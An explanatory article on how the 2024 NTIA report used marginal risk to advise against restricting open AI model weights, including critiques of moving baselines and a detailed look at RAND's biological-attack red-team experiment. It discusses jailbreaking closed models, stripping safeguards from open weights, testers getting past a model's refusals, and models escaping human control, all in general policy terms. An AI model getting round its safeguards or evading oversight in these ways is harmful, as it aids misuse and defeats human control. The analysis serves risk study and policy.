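# How the 2024 NTIA report used marginal risk to decide against restricting open model weights

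## The question put to the Commerce Department and the answer it gave

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. On 30 July 2024 it published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report to President Joe Biden on whether the government should limit the public release of powerful AI models. NTIA advised against limits for the time being, but said the government should start watching for dangers that might justify them later. It based this advice on marginal risk, the additional risk that widely available weights introduce compared with closed models or other technologies.

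### Model weights, and what follows from releasing them

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long series of calculations. Model weights are the numbers in those calculations that the developer adjusts during training, running the model on a very large set of examples until its outputs serve the developer's objective. The model's architecture, training data and training procedure also affect how well it performs, but someone who has the weights, and the software and hardware to run them, has a working model without having paid to train one. The weights are stored as a file. A model with 405 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 810 gigabytes.

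Some developers keep that file private. People use these closed models through an app, a website, or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send inputs and receive outputs. Other developers make their models open-weight by posting the file for anyone to download. NTIA named Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that had done this, though not always with their most advanced models.

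A developer can also choose an option between releasing weights freely and keeping them private. It can give them only to vetted researchers, widen access in stages, or attach a licence that forbids certain uses, although NTIA noted that such licences can be hard to enforce. "Open weights" is a narrower term than "open source", since a company can publish the weights and keep the training data private. "Open source" comes from software, and computer scientists disagree about what it means for AI.

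NTIA identified three consequences of making model weights public. The first is that other people can change the model. They can fine-tune it by training it further on new examples, perhaps in a language that was underrepresented in the original data. They can shrink it by storing the weights at lower precision or removing some of them, and they can merge it with other models. These changes usually take far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. People can also use the same techniques for harm. Someone with the weights can remove the developer's safeguards, such as content filters and training to refuse certain requests, and share the altered model.

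Closed models have a weaker version of this problem. Users "jailbreak" them with cleverly worded prompts, and some companies allow fine-tuning through the API. But according to NTIA, the company running a closed model can respond by screening the data that users send or mixing safety examples into their fine-tuning data. Those countermeasures do not reliably work once the weights are released.

The second consequence is that the developer can no longer control the model or see what people do with it. It cannot withdraw access from a user who turns out to be a criminal, because that user no longer depends on the developer. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the file down, but people who already have it can share it in other ways. The French company Mistral AI skipped the hosting sites when it released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces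 of a file directly to one another and no single party is in charge.

Third, users can run the model on their own computers or on rented ones. A hospital or a bank can use it without sending confidential records to an AI company. But because the company doesn't see what users send to the model, it can't spot misuse.

Together these facts make release close to irreversible. NTIA wrote that it "cannot feasibly be reversed", as with any digital data on the internet. It acknowledged that legal tools such as takedown requests work better on very large or heavily used models, because people tend to run these in commercial data centres, where a company can receive the legal demand. That limits some uses of a released model but does not recall the copies. Later assessments agree with NTIA. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote in *Beyond the binary* that nobody can contain open-weight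 models after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as the International Institute for Sustainable Development summarised it in *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace for open-weight models.

A developer or government that holds back a harmless model loses some benefits but can release it the next year, whereas no later decision can recover a dangerous model once it has been released. A restriction is therefore most effective before release, when the people deciding know least about what the model will do in the world.

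### The task in section 4.6

The inquiry began on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.6 of the order states that public weights can bring substantial benefits to innovation but also substantial security risks, "such as the removal of safeguards ...". It gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA and consulting the Secretary of State, 270 days to seek public input and send the President a report on the benefits, risks and implications of models with public weights, with recommendations on policy and regulation.

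The consultation had to cover the risks of people fine-tuning the models or removing their safeguards, and the benefits to research, including AI safety research. It also had to cover possible voluntary, regulatory and international ways of managing the risks. In Section 4.2 of the same order, Biden told the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful models to report on their training plans, on who held the weights and how the weights were protected, and on the results of safety tests. Section 4.6 did not require such reports from developers who wanted to publish weights.

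It applied to "dual-use foundation models", a term the order defines by several conditions together. The model must have learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision, a method in which it learns to predict parts of the data from other parts without human labels. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters, which for this purpose means weights, and be usable across a wide range of contexts. And it must show, or be easy to modify so that it shows, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

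- by substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- by enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities;
- by evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model meets the definition even if its developer ships it with safeguards against these uses. This clause is important for open-weight models because users can easily remove the safeguards.

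The size condition fits less well. NTIA took "tens of billions" of parameters to mean 10 billion or more and admitted that this left out many capable open-weight models. Its *Recommendations* chapter gave the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which came out after Biden signed the order. That model, with about 8 billion parameters, beat Meta's older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks, yet only the older model was large enough to count. Many image and video generators also have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Biden's question was formally about large models, but NTIA discussed some harms from small ones anyway.

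NTIA applied the condition of dangerous capability more loosely. It used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms while conceding that not every foundation model has dual-use abilities, and it described Mixtral 8x7B in passing as a dual-use foundation model without linking it to any dangerous task. This was probably unavoidable, because the definition, applied strictly, covers only models that perform well at dangerous tasks or could easily be made to, and a large part of NTIA's task was to find out whether any open-weight model did so. As a result, its advice reads as advice about large open-weight models in general.

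### From the request for comment to publication

NTIA opened the consultation on 21 February 2024 with a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), and set a deadline of 27 March. Among dozens of questions, NTIA asked whether anyone could estimate the time between the appearance of a closed model and that of an open model with similar performance. It also asked whether control of weights already in circulation could be regained, and at what cost, and whether weights should count as "widely available" once 10,000 entities had them or only at a million. On security, it asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and of other software and information resources. Marginal risk rests on this comparison, which NTIA had set out five months before the report appeared. Most of the commenters who addressed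 the comparison accepted it as the right one.

On 5 April NTIA (2024) announced that it had received 332 written comments. It also held two public events with policy and technology experts, and it later said it based the report largely on what it heard through this outreach.

The 270-day deadline was 26 July 2024. That day the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) that the Commerce Department had prepared the report and would release it soon. The department published it four days later.

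In between the consultation and the answer, the models had moved. On 23 July, a week before publication, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. In *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) the company called it the first openly available model to rival the best closed ones in areas such as general knowledge, mathematics and translation. There is outside support for a claim of that kind: Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, records on its page for *Llama 3.1-405B* that the model ranked second of the 67 it was tracking at the time. Meta conceded that an average developer would struggle to run something so large, and had halved the precision of the weights so that the model would fit on a single server. By NTIA's own account of irreversibility, any restriction Biden might have adopted in August would have come too late for this model. (Epoch AI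 has since moved it down to 169th of 248, which gives some idea of how fast a judgement about current models goes out of date.)

The politics of open models had also changed. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press, in *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (2024), described the report as the US government's first on the industry's dispute over openness. OpenAI argued for keeping models closed to guard against misuse, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lobbied for open release. JD Vance, the Republican candidate for vice-president in that year's election, had spoken strongly in favour of open-source AI. Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA, told O'Brien that a year earlier people had been talking about AI systems becoming too powerful, and that the report took "a more balanced view".

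### What NTIA concluded

NTIA considered three courses for the government: restrict the availability of weights for dual-use foundation models; continuously evaluate the models and build the capacity to respond to dangers; or accept openness as it stood, or actively promote it. NTIA chose the second. It recommended that the government not restrict the wide availability of these models' weights "at this time", but keep open the option of restricting certain classes of them in future.

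NTIA based this on its finding that the evidence was "not sufficient to definitively determine" either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. Quotations of the finding often leave out one of these halves. The wording in the recommendations is slightly different, saying there was not enough evidence on marginal risks to conclude that restrictions were "currently appropriate" or that they never would be. Ruling restrictions out is harder than justifying them, because it requires showing that no future model could ever call for them, not just that they are needed now. It is hard to imagine what evidence could show that, so in the second half of the finding NTIA was mainly declining to promise developers anything about later models.

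NTIA's publicity favoured openness more strongly than its report did. In its press release, headlined "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", NTIA (2024) spoke of "embracing openness", although promoting openness belonged to the third course, which NTIA had not adopted as its overall approach. It did recommend that the government encourage innovation alongside the monitoring. In the same release, NTIA advised the government to refrain from "immediately restricting" open weights, and in a fact sheet of the same day NTIA (2024) limited the advice to "currently available systems". Those qualifiers match the report, which did not conclude that open models are safe.

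NTIA proposed an ongoing three-step programme instead of restrictions. First, the government would collect evidence through audits, research, and indicators tied to specific risks. It would then evaluate that evidence by comparing the indicators with thresholds fixed in advance and measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones. If the evaluation justified it, the government would act, either by restricting access to models or by other means, such as controlling the physical materials a weapon needs. NTIA acknowledged that much of this did not exist yet, and wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks.

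The report was advice to the President and was not binding. It created no new rules for developers and did not require any agency to build the monitoring programme. NTIA did not settle whether the government had the legal power to restrict weights, though it mentioned export-control law and new legislation from Congress as possible routes. The order that had commissioned the report was rescinded less than six months later, on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

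## The three conditions that make a risk marginal

NTIA found too little evidence of marginal risk to settle whether the government should restrict open weights. How much evidence there is depends on what counts as marginal, which depends on the baseline, or what the new release is compared with. The same open model can look dangerous compared with a search engine but unremarkable compared with a closed model that users can trick into giving the same help.

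### Where the concept came from

The concept of marginal risk came from a group of researchers based mostly at Stanford and Princeton. In December 2023, soon after Biden signed the order, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) asked in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* how much open models increase risk compared with closed models or technologies people already had, such as search engines. They thought many warnings about open models skipped this question. Several studies had claimed that open models could teach people to make biological weapons, without acknowledging that the same information was on Wikipedia and in US National Academies publications. An attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to work in it.

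Bommasani and colleagues wrote that rigorous evidence of marginal risk "remains quite limited" for most kinds of misuse, and that policymakers needed better analysis than they had. They did not conclude that open models were safe. They later turned the brief into a peer-reviewed journal article.

On 27 February 2024, six days after NTIA opened its consultation, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the question into a procedure. The 25 authors included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which release or host open models, so some of them had an interest in the answer. They adapted the procedure from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps:

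1. Identify the threat. Name the misuse, how it would happen, and who would attempt it with what resources, since a lone hacker and a state agency work differently.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Criminals were sending fraudulent emails long before they had language models.
3. Establish the existing defences without open models. These can be technical, like spam filters, or legal, like the laws against distributing child sexual abuse material.
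4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. An open model adds little if it repeats what is on Wikipedia, or if it writes a scam email that the usual filter will catch anyway.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk. Open models may themselves help, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become to run.

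Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They considered the six insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them flawed. They also assessed two threats themselves, and found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software vulnerabilities and a considerable one for fake sexual images of real people. The procedure can therefore count against open models, whatever the interests of some of its designers.

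Kapoor and colleagues said that their marginal risk framework could not be used to decide whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits and does not count the downsides of keeping a model closed. It also misses risks that nobody has thought of yet, and they left out scenarios in which AI escapes human control. NTIA had to advise on release policy, so it extended the idea to marginal benefits and applied the same conditions to risks and benefits, but it did not provide a common scale for weighing them.

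### What NTIA required

To its general definition, which compares open weights with closed models "or" other technologies, NTIA added three conditions that the risks and benefits in its assessment had to meet:

- **Compared with closed models.** The size of the risk must differ between dual-use foundation models with public weights and those without. A risk that arises equally from both is not marginal.
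- **Compared with other technology and other AI.** The risk must be greater for dual-use foundation models than for non-AI technologies, and greater than for AI models outside the order's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- **Compared with open models already released.** The risk must come from models whose weights will become public in future, over and above the risk from those already public.

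One of the two reasons for these comparisons is consistency. Biden had asked about open-weight models specifically, and a rule aimed only at them makes little sense if closed models or search engines create the same problem. NTIA said considering marginal risk helps avoid restrictions "unduly stricter" than those on alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks.

The other reason, effectiveness, explains the last condition, the comparison with models already released. Nobody can recall public weights, so a restriction can only prevent the risk that a new release would add. NTIA noted that this comparison matters most for policies that restrict weights. A government could still respond to a model released years ago in other ways, such as improving email filters or controlling laboratory materials.

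### Wordings that do not match

NTIA used more than one definition of marginal risk. Its executive summary describes marginal risks as risks "unique to" the deployment of open-weight models relative to existing technologies, including closed models. Read literally, that definition would exclude almost every risk, including fake sexual images, which people made with photo-editing software before they had AI and can also make with closed models. The three conditions require only a difference or an increase, which is much easier to meet.

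Meta later adopted something close to the literal version. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes Meta's February 2025 safety policy, under which a model reaches the critical threshold if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two equally dangerous models were available, neither would be strictly necessary for the catastrophe, and someone applying the policy literally could clear both.

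The word "or" in NTIA's general definition creates another difficulty, because a risk could count as marginal if it exceeds that of either closed models or other technologies. Bommasani and colleagues did treat these as separate questions that a researcher could ask one at a time. But NTIA also wrote of risks that "satisfy all three conditions", and when it found a marginal risk from AI-generated abuse imagery, it found an increase over both closed models and existing technologies. That supports the stricter reading, that a risk must meet every condition, at least for those two comparisons.

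In the chapter on society, NTIA quoted a third version, which counts only harm "by intentional misuse". The wording comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who were studying misuse. It excludes unintended harm, such as a model giving bad medical advice by accident or a lender's software discriminating without anyone having planned it. NTIA evidently did not apply this restriction, since it went on to discuss false information that models produce unintentionally, and discrimination in lending and health care.

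These discrepancies affect how much evidence to expect. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tests of whether AI helps people with weapons or cyberattacks typically compare the model with internet search. A well-run test of this kind could establish a marginal risk on the looser reading of "or", but on the strict reading it covers only part of one condition, because it leaves out small models, closed models and the open models already in circulation. The evidence NTIA reported was therefore thin partly because its definition requires a study to make so many comparisons.

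### An example with invented numbers

Suppose testers ask people without specialist training to attempt a harmful task. In this invented example, 10% succeed with web search alone, 13% with the best open model already released, 14% with a jailbroken closed model, and 15% with a new open model.

Uplift is how much better people do with the new model than with a baseline. It is 5 percentage points when the baseline is web search, 2 when it is existing open models, and 1 when it is the jailbroken closed model. All three figures are correct, but a reported uplift is incomplete unless it names the baseline.

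If the new model has to exceed every baseline, its marginal risk is the smallest of the differences:

marginal risk = new success rate − highest baseline success rate = 15% − 14% = 1 point

If the new model's success rate were lowered to 13.5%, it would still beat web search by 3.5 points and existing open models by half a point, but it would be half a point worse than the jailbroken closed model. It would pose a marginal risk if beating any one of the three were enough, but not under NTIA's conditions, which require it to beat all three.

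*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), published a month before NTIA's report, recommends stating increases in absolute rather than relative terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. An increase from 10% to 15% can be described as a rise of 5 percentage points or a rise of 50%, and the second sounds more alarming whatever the task.

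Risk also depends on how many people attempt the task, as well as on their success rate. Suppose 1,000 people a year would attempt it with the closed model and 140 would succeed. With the new open model, suppose 1,200 would attempt it, perhaps because the model is free and nobody can ban them, and 180 would succeed. The success rate would rise by 1 percentage point, from 14% to 15%, and there would be 40 more successes a year. NTIA recognised this effect when it listed wider access and easier distribution among the ways open weights might increase the danger from weapons. A laboratory test that gives every participant a working model will not detect the effect of wider access.

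### Three cases that strain the definition

The first is a harm that a jailbroken closed model also enables. If the closed model helps a user who finds the right wording, and the open model helps just as much once someone has removed its safeguards, the open model poses no marginal risk under NTIA's conditions. A good argument for this result comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who wanted analysts to examine how well closed models' safeguards work instead of assuming that closed models are inherently safer. For weapons, NTIA said it remained unclear how the risk of jailbreaking future closed models would compare with that of altering open ones.

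But the comparison can change after release. Suppose both models give a 14% success rate when the open one is released. A month later, the closed developer blocks the jailbreak and its model's rate falls to 11%. The open model now poses a marginal risk of 3 percentage points, although it has not changed, and nobody can withdraw it. The gap could also shrink if someone found a better jailbreak for the closed model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts marginal risk as useful but warns that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm the release could cause later. NTIA's conditions do not specify a period for the comparison. A period of years would be sensible given what NTIA wrote about irreversibility, and it would require forecasting how well both models' safeguards will hold up instead of measuring them once.

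NTIA said that a government considering a restriction should ask whether future models would present "substantially greater" marginal risks or benefits than existing ones. It did not quantify "substantially", but a model that scores only a point or two higher than a public one would presumably not qualify. This is reasonable for a single decision, since blocking a model that scores 15% leaves one that scores 13% available to everyone.

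Even a model that is no better than its predecessor can add risk, though. Williams and colleagues studied a slightly different case, in which companies allow themselves to weaken their safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. They asked when another risky model would leave total risk unchanged. For deliberate misuse, criminals would have to know about the existing dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They doubted all three conditions. For example, a criminal may well use a famous model without knowing that a more obscure one would have helped more.

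These conditions also apply to open releases, and they are harder to meet for unintended harms. If a model sometimes encourages suicide, the harm grows with the number of people who talk to it, so a second such model with its own users adds harm even if it is no worse than the first. Williams and colleagues also consider models that might escape human control. They note that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping, adding a second could double the probability.

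The last case is a small model below the order's size threshold. In NTIA's own example, Llama 3 8B is below the threshold but beats Llama 2 70B, which is above it, on several benchmarks. NTIA did not say that either was dangerous, but suppose they were equally good at some harmful task. The risk from the 70B model would not be marginal, because a model outside the definition creates it too. The risk from the 8B model would not be marginal either, because it is not a dual-use foundation model. Perversely, the analysis would stop counting the danger once a smaller model, which is cheaper to run and easier to spread, could also pose it.

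The comparison has some merit. In a comment that NTIA quoted, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said that controlling the spread of smaller models would be much harder, if not impossible. If that is right, and a small model carries the same risk, restricting the large one achieves little. But this is an argument only against that restriction, since the risk still exists and may still come from open weights.

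NTIA did not follow its own rule here. Its finding on abuse imagery rested partly on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was already public and had 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of the minimum. NTIA's clearest finding of marginal risk therefore concerns a harm that fails the size comparison, if strictly applied, and does not depend on future releases. NTIA said it had extrapolated from models too small for its remit when discussing effects on society. It also thought that sufficiently capable biological design tools, which are AI systems that help design proteins or DNA, deserved attention at any size.

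For future monitoring, NTIA recommended ten factors in place of a single size threshold. They include parameter count, the computing power used in training, the quality and confidentiality of the training data, how many people use the model, and how well it performs on particular tasks. A model like Llama 3 8B could then attract attention for what it does. NTIA did not revise the conditions to match, so they still compare models above and below the old threshold.

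### Small increments that add up

A series of releases creates a problem that isn't visible in any single release. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of people succeed at a harmful task using web search. Developers then release five open models, and each one raises the success rate by 2 percentage points.

| Open release | Success rate | Gain over the previous baseline | Gain over web search |
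|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 14% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third | 16% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 18% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 20% | 2 points | 10 points |

If a government intervened only when a release added more than 3 points to what was already public, it would never intervene, even as the success rate doubled. If it measured from web search instead, it would intervene at the second release. NTIA's third condition leads to the first outcome, because each release raises the baseline for the next. The closed-model baseline also moves as those models improve. Web search changes more slowly, but a risk must exceed every baseline, so a large gain over web search cannot make up for a small gain over the others.

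Several later papers make this objection. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* says that comparing a new model with other available models can be useful for judging a single release, but warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily let total risk grow exponentially. It calls it a "slippery slope" to make open-weight releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. Under the second baseline, each model can appear to add little risk while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The paper recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it reaches that point.

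Williams and colleagues call the same process a "boiling frog" dynamic, and note that companies are not usually allowed to judge their safety by their competitors'. They find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline lower its standards because another airline has killed more people. European transport regulation does use a relative test, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. That standard rises as systems get safer, whereas a standard based on the most dangerous AI model on the market falls each time a more dangerous one is released.

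NTIA wrote that its approach "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" merely because equally unsafe systems already exist, and that the government should manage the risks of open and closed models alike. But none of the three conditions reflects this caveat. A risk that open and closed models share does not meet the condition that compares open models with closed ones, and NTIA left it to general AI policy, which might not address it.

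The forum post *marginal risk is bs* criticizes this weakness more generally, targeting AI developers as a whole. It argues that institutions now use the concept to justify unacceptable risks. Simple arithmetic gives this argument some support. If three developers each had an independent 50% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 87.5%, compared with 75% without the third developer. The third developer therefore adds only 12.5 percentage points, despite its own 50% chance of causing a disaster, and each of the others could say the same.

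The moving baseline still suits some decisions. If four models are already public and an official has to decide about the fifth, blocking it prevents 2 points of risk, and the other 8 can no longer be prevented. But a government that sets a policy in advance is deciding about all five models, so it should consider all 10 points. NTIA was advising on policy, so it needed the total at least as much as the figure for the fifth model alone. The objection to the moving baseline would be weaker if jailbroken closed models were improving just as fast and were just as easy to obtain, because restricting open models would then prevent little of the 10 points.

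Researchers agree more on the concept of marginal risk than on the baseline for measuring it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk, relative to alternatives such as closed models or other technologies. Seven months earlier, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* noted that for many AI risks it was unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whose. It added that if companies also included the systems they expected from competitors, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

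Both fixed and moving baselines have been used since. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a fixed baseline, the risk without language models, which it estimates from historical rates, past incidents and expert judgement. It notes that this step applies somewhat differently to scenarios in which humans lose control of AI, which have no baseline. AI companies have tended to use a moving baseline. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores such policies, marked Google DeepMind down for allowing that comparison to justify deployment.

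The disagreement continues. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still use inconsistent baselines, whereas most older safety-critical industries judge acceptable risk against a stable one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes the heaviest testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones and lighter checks for those well below. This concentrates testing on the releases that would add the most risk, but as closed models improve, increasingly capable open models will qualify for the lighter checks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (August 2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models would add compared with closed ones.

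NTIA's proposed monitoring could catch some of the risk that accumulates across releases, because the sample decision table in its appendix tracks who could make a weapon with a model's help rather than how much the latest release adds. But NTIA also wanted marginal risks to substantially outweigh marginal benefits before the government considered intervening. An official who applied that test to each release separately would again be comparing each release with the previous one.

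## What the report found for weapons, cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery

NTIA's definition of marginal risk calls for several comparisons, but in 2024 it seldom had evidence for more than one. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, NTIA relied on a comparison between AI and the internet and concluded that no model added anything. On cyberattacks, it had a report of criminals using an open model but no baseline for comparison, and it called the marginal risk unclear. Sexual abuse imagery was the only one of the three areas where it found that open weights had clearly increased the danger beyond what closed models and older technology had created.

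### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

On weapons, the *Public Safety* chapter of NTIA's 2024 report separated language models, which mostly repeat information that is already public, from biological design tools, which could produce new information. Open weights might make either kind more dangerous, because people can train the model further on specialised data. In its comment to NTIA, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that less than a month after the release of Evo, an open biological design tool, someone had trained it further on data about a class of viruses that infect humans. Nobody reported any harm from this case, but the center concluded that a developer's decision to leave dangerous capabilities out of an open model is "far from final".

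NTIA then stated flatly that "[n]o current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" on these tasks relative to public information on the internet. In the endnote, it cited no supporting study and gave only a counterpoint, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

Elsewhere in the same passage, NTIA was more careful. It wrote that it "remains unclear" how the weapons information people can get from open models compares with what they can get from closed models and search engines, and it warned that earlier evaluations might not cover all the available models. If NTIA did not know how models compare with a search engine, it could not know that none of them is better. Its flat statement that none is better makes more sense as a claim that nobody had yet demonstrated uplift.

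If the statement was right, it settled the question for 2024. Under NTIA's conditions, a risk must exceed every baseline, so an open model that is no more useful than a search engine poses no marginal risk, whatever closed models can do. NTIA could therefore rely on a study that did not compare open models with closed ones. It cited that study four times in the weapons passage.

### The RAND experiment

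Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported the experiment for RAND, a US research organisation, in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They used red-teaming, in which small teams of researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack, to test whether language models improved the plans.

Twelve teams of three worked on four scenarios, which included a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe and a private military company preparing for a conventional war. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two had the internet and a language model, either LLM A or LLM B. The researchers assigned the teams at random and gave them seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person.

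Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the scores for the biological and operational sides of each plan with a geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

The researchers used a geometric mean instead of an ordinary average because an attack needs both its operations and its biology to work. One team with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was √(4.50 × 1.25) = 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88.

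The viability scores were:

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points lower than the teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No team produced a plan that the specialists considered satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what the models could usefully help with. They noted that they had not measured how far beyond, and advised people to keep monitoring models as they improved.

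The experiment had so few teams that it could easily have missed a real effect. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The experiment therefore did not rule out an improvement of 0.8 points on an average of 3.5, which would be large enough to matter.

A single team's score could also shift the overall result. The internet-only team in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and scored lowest of the four teams without a model. If that scenario were excluded, the teams with models would trail those without by nearly 0.6 points instead of 0.22.

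Partway through, the researchers added a team highly experienced with language models because others were struggling to get useful answers. It earned the highest score, 5.24, which Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted was almost double the average of the corresponding teams. Mouton and colleagues attributed the result to diligent reading of academic papers, not to skill with the model, and concluded that a team's make-up mattered more than its access to AI. The extra team's plan also faced less scrutiny, because only four specialists scored it and it did not go through the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

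The chat logs are the most relevant evidence for open weights. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. People who download an open model can remove these refusals, so the experiment may have understated what the same model could do without them. The results for LLM B make this less likely, because its users found it more willing to talk and some got past its safeguards easily, yet they still scored lower on average than the teams without a model. They may have lost time checking its answers, some of which were unreliable. The models dated from summer 2023, and their lack of useful knowledge seems to have held the teams back at least as much as their safeguards did.

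Biden's order was concerned with non-experts, but the experiment included few of them. Mouton and colleagues suggested that each of the twelve teams include someone with relevant biology experience. They added two teams with little knowledge of either biology or language models, and these came last and third from last of all 15, despite having a model. No such team worked with the internet alone, so there is no way to tell whether the model helped them. The experiment also tested only written plans, not laboratory work, which the researchers expected to be harder, and it did not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

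At about the same time, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a test with biology experts and students. GPT-4, a closed model, gave them "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, which was too small to be conclusive. NTIA's chapter did not cite this test. The two experiments support the claim that nobody had clearly shown uplift by early 2024. NTIA made the broader claim that no current model offered any uplift, which also covered newer models that neither experiment had tested, such as Llama 3.1 405B.

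### Evidence on biological weapons since 2024

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review published in December 2024, supported NTIA's conclusion but cast doubt on the research behind it. It covered both language models and biological tools, and found that the models then available did not pose an immediate risk. It also found that the existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in their methods or in how openly those methods were reported. If the studies are weak, neither their failure to find uplift nor their warnings are strong evidence about the risk.

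A year later, RAND published a very different assessment of newer models. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that flawed safety assessments were creating a false sense of security. It objected in particular to the argument that a chatbot can't help much because making a weapon depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people normally acquire by doing something rather than by reading about it. NTIA had used a similar argument in 2024, when it wrote that information might not be the highest barrier because someone still needs expertise and laboratory equipment to produce a pathogen, toxin or chemical.

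Brent and McKelvey gave the example of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They also drew on past efforts to document how scientists produce contagious viruses. From these cases, they identified what makes such technical projects succeed and argued that language models can put those elements into words.

The Norwegian case is good evidence that the need for tacit knowledge does not always stop a determined person. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the man succeeded before modern language models existed, using sources already available to him. Making an explosive is also a different problem from making a living virus. Mouton and colleagues had noted that a terrorism database recorded 209,706 attacks in 50 years, of which only 36 used biological weapons, and that the median death toll of those 36 was zero. Something has evidently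 been stopping people, even if it is not the need for tacit knowledge, and it could be a lack of interest as much as a lack of ability.

However, the 2024 finding no longer describes current models. NTIA warned that future models might pose a risk if they became significantly better at multi-step reasoning, or if developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected weapons data. Models have since become much better at multi-step reasoning, so an experiment with models from summer 2023 is very weak evidence of what a person could do with one from 2026.

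If Brent and McKelvey are right that current models help people beyond what the internet offers, NTIA's reason for finding no marginal risk would no longer hold. Showing that open weights add risk would still require a comparison with closed models, which NTIA could skip because it had compared open models with the internet. An argument that AI can now put laboratory know-how into words applies to both open and closed models.

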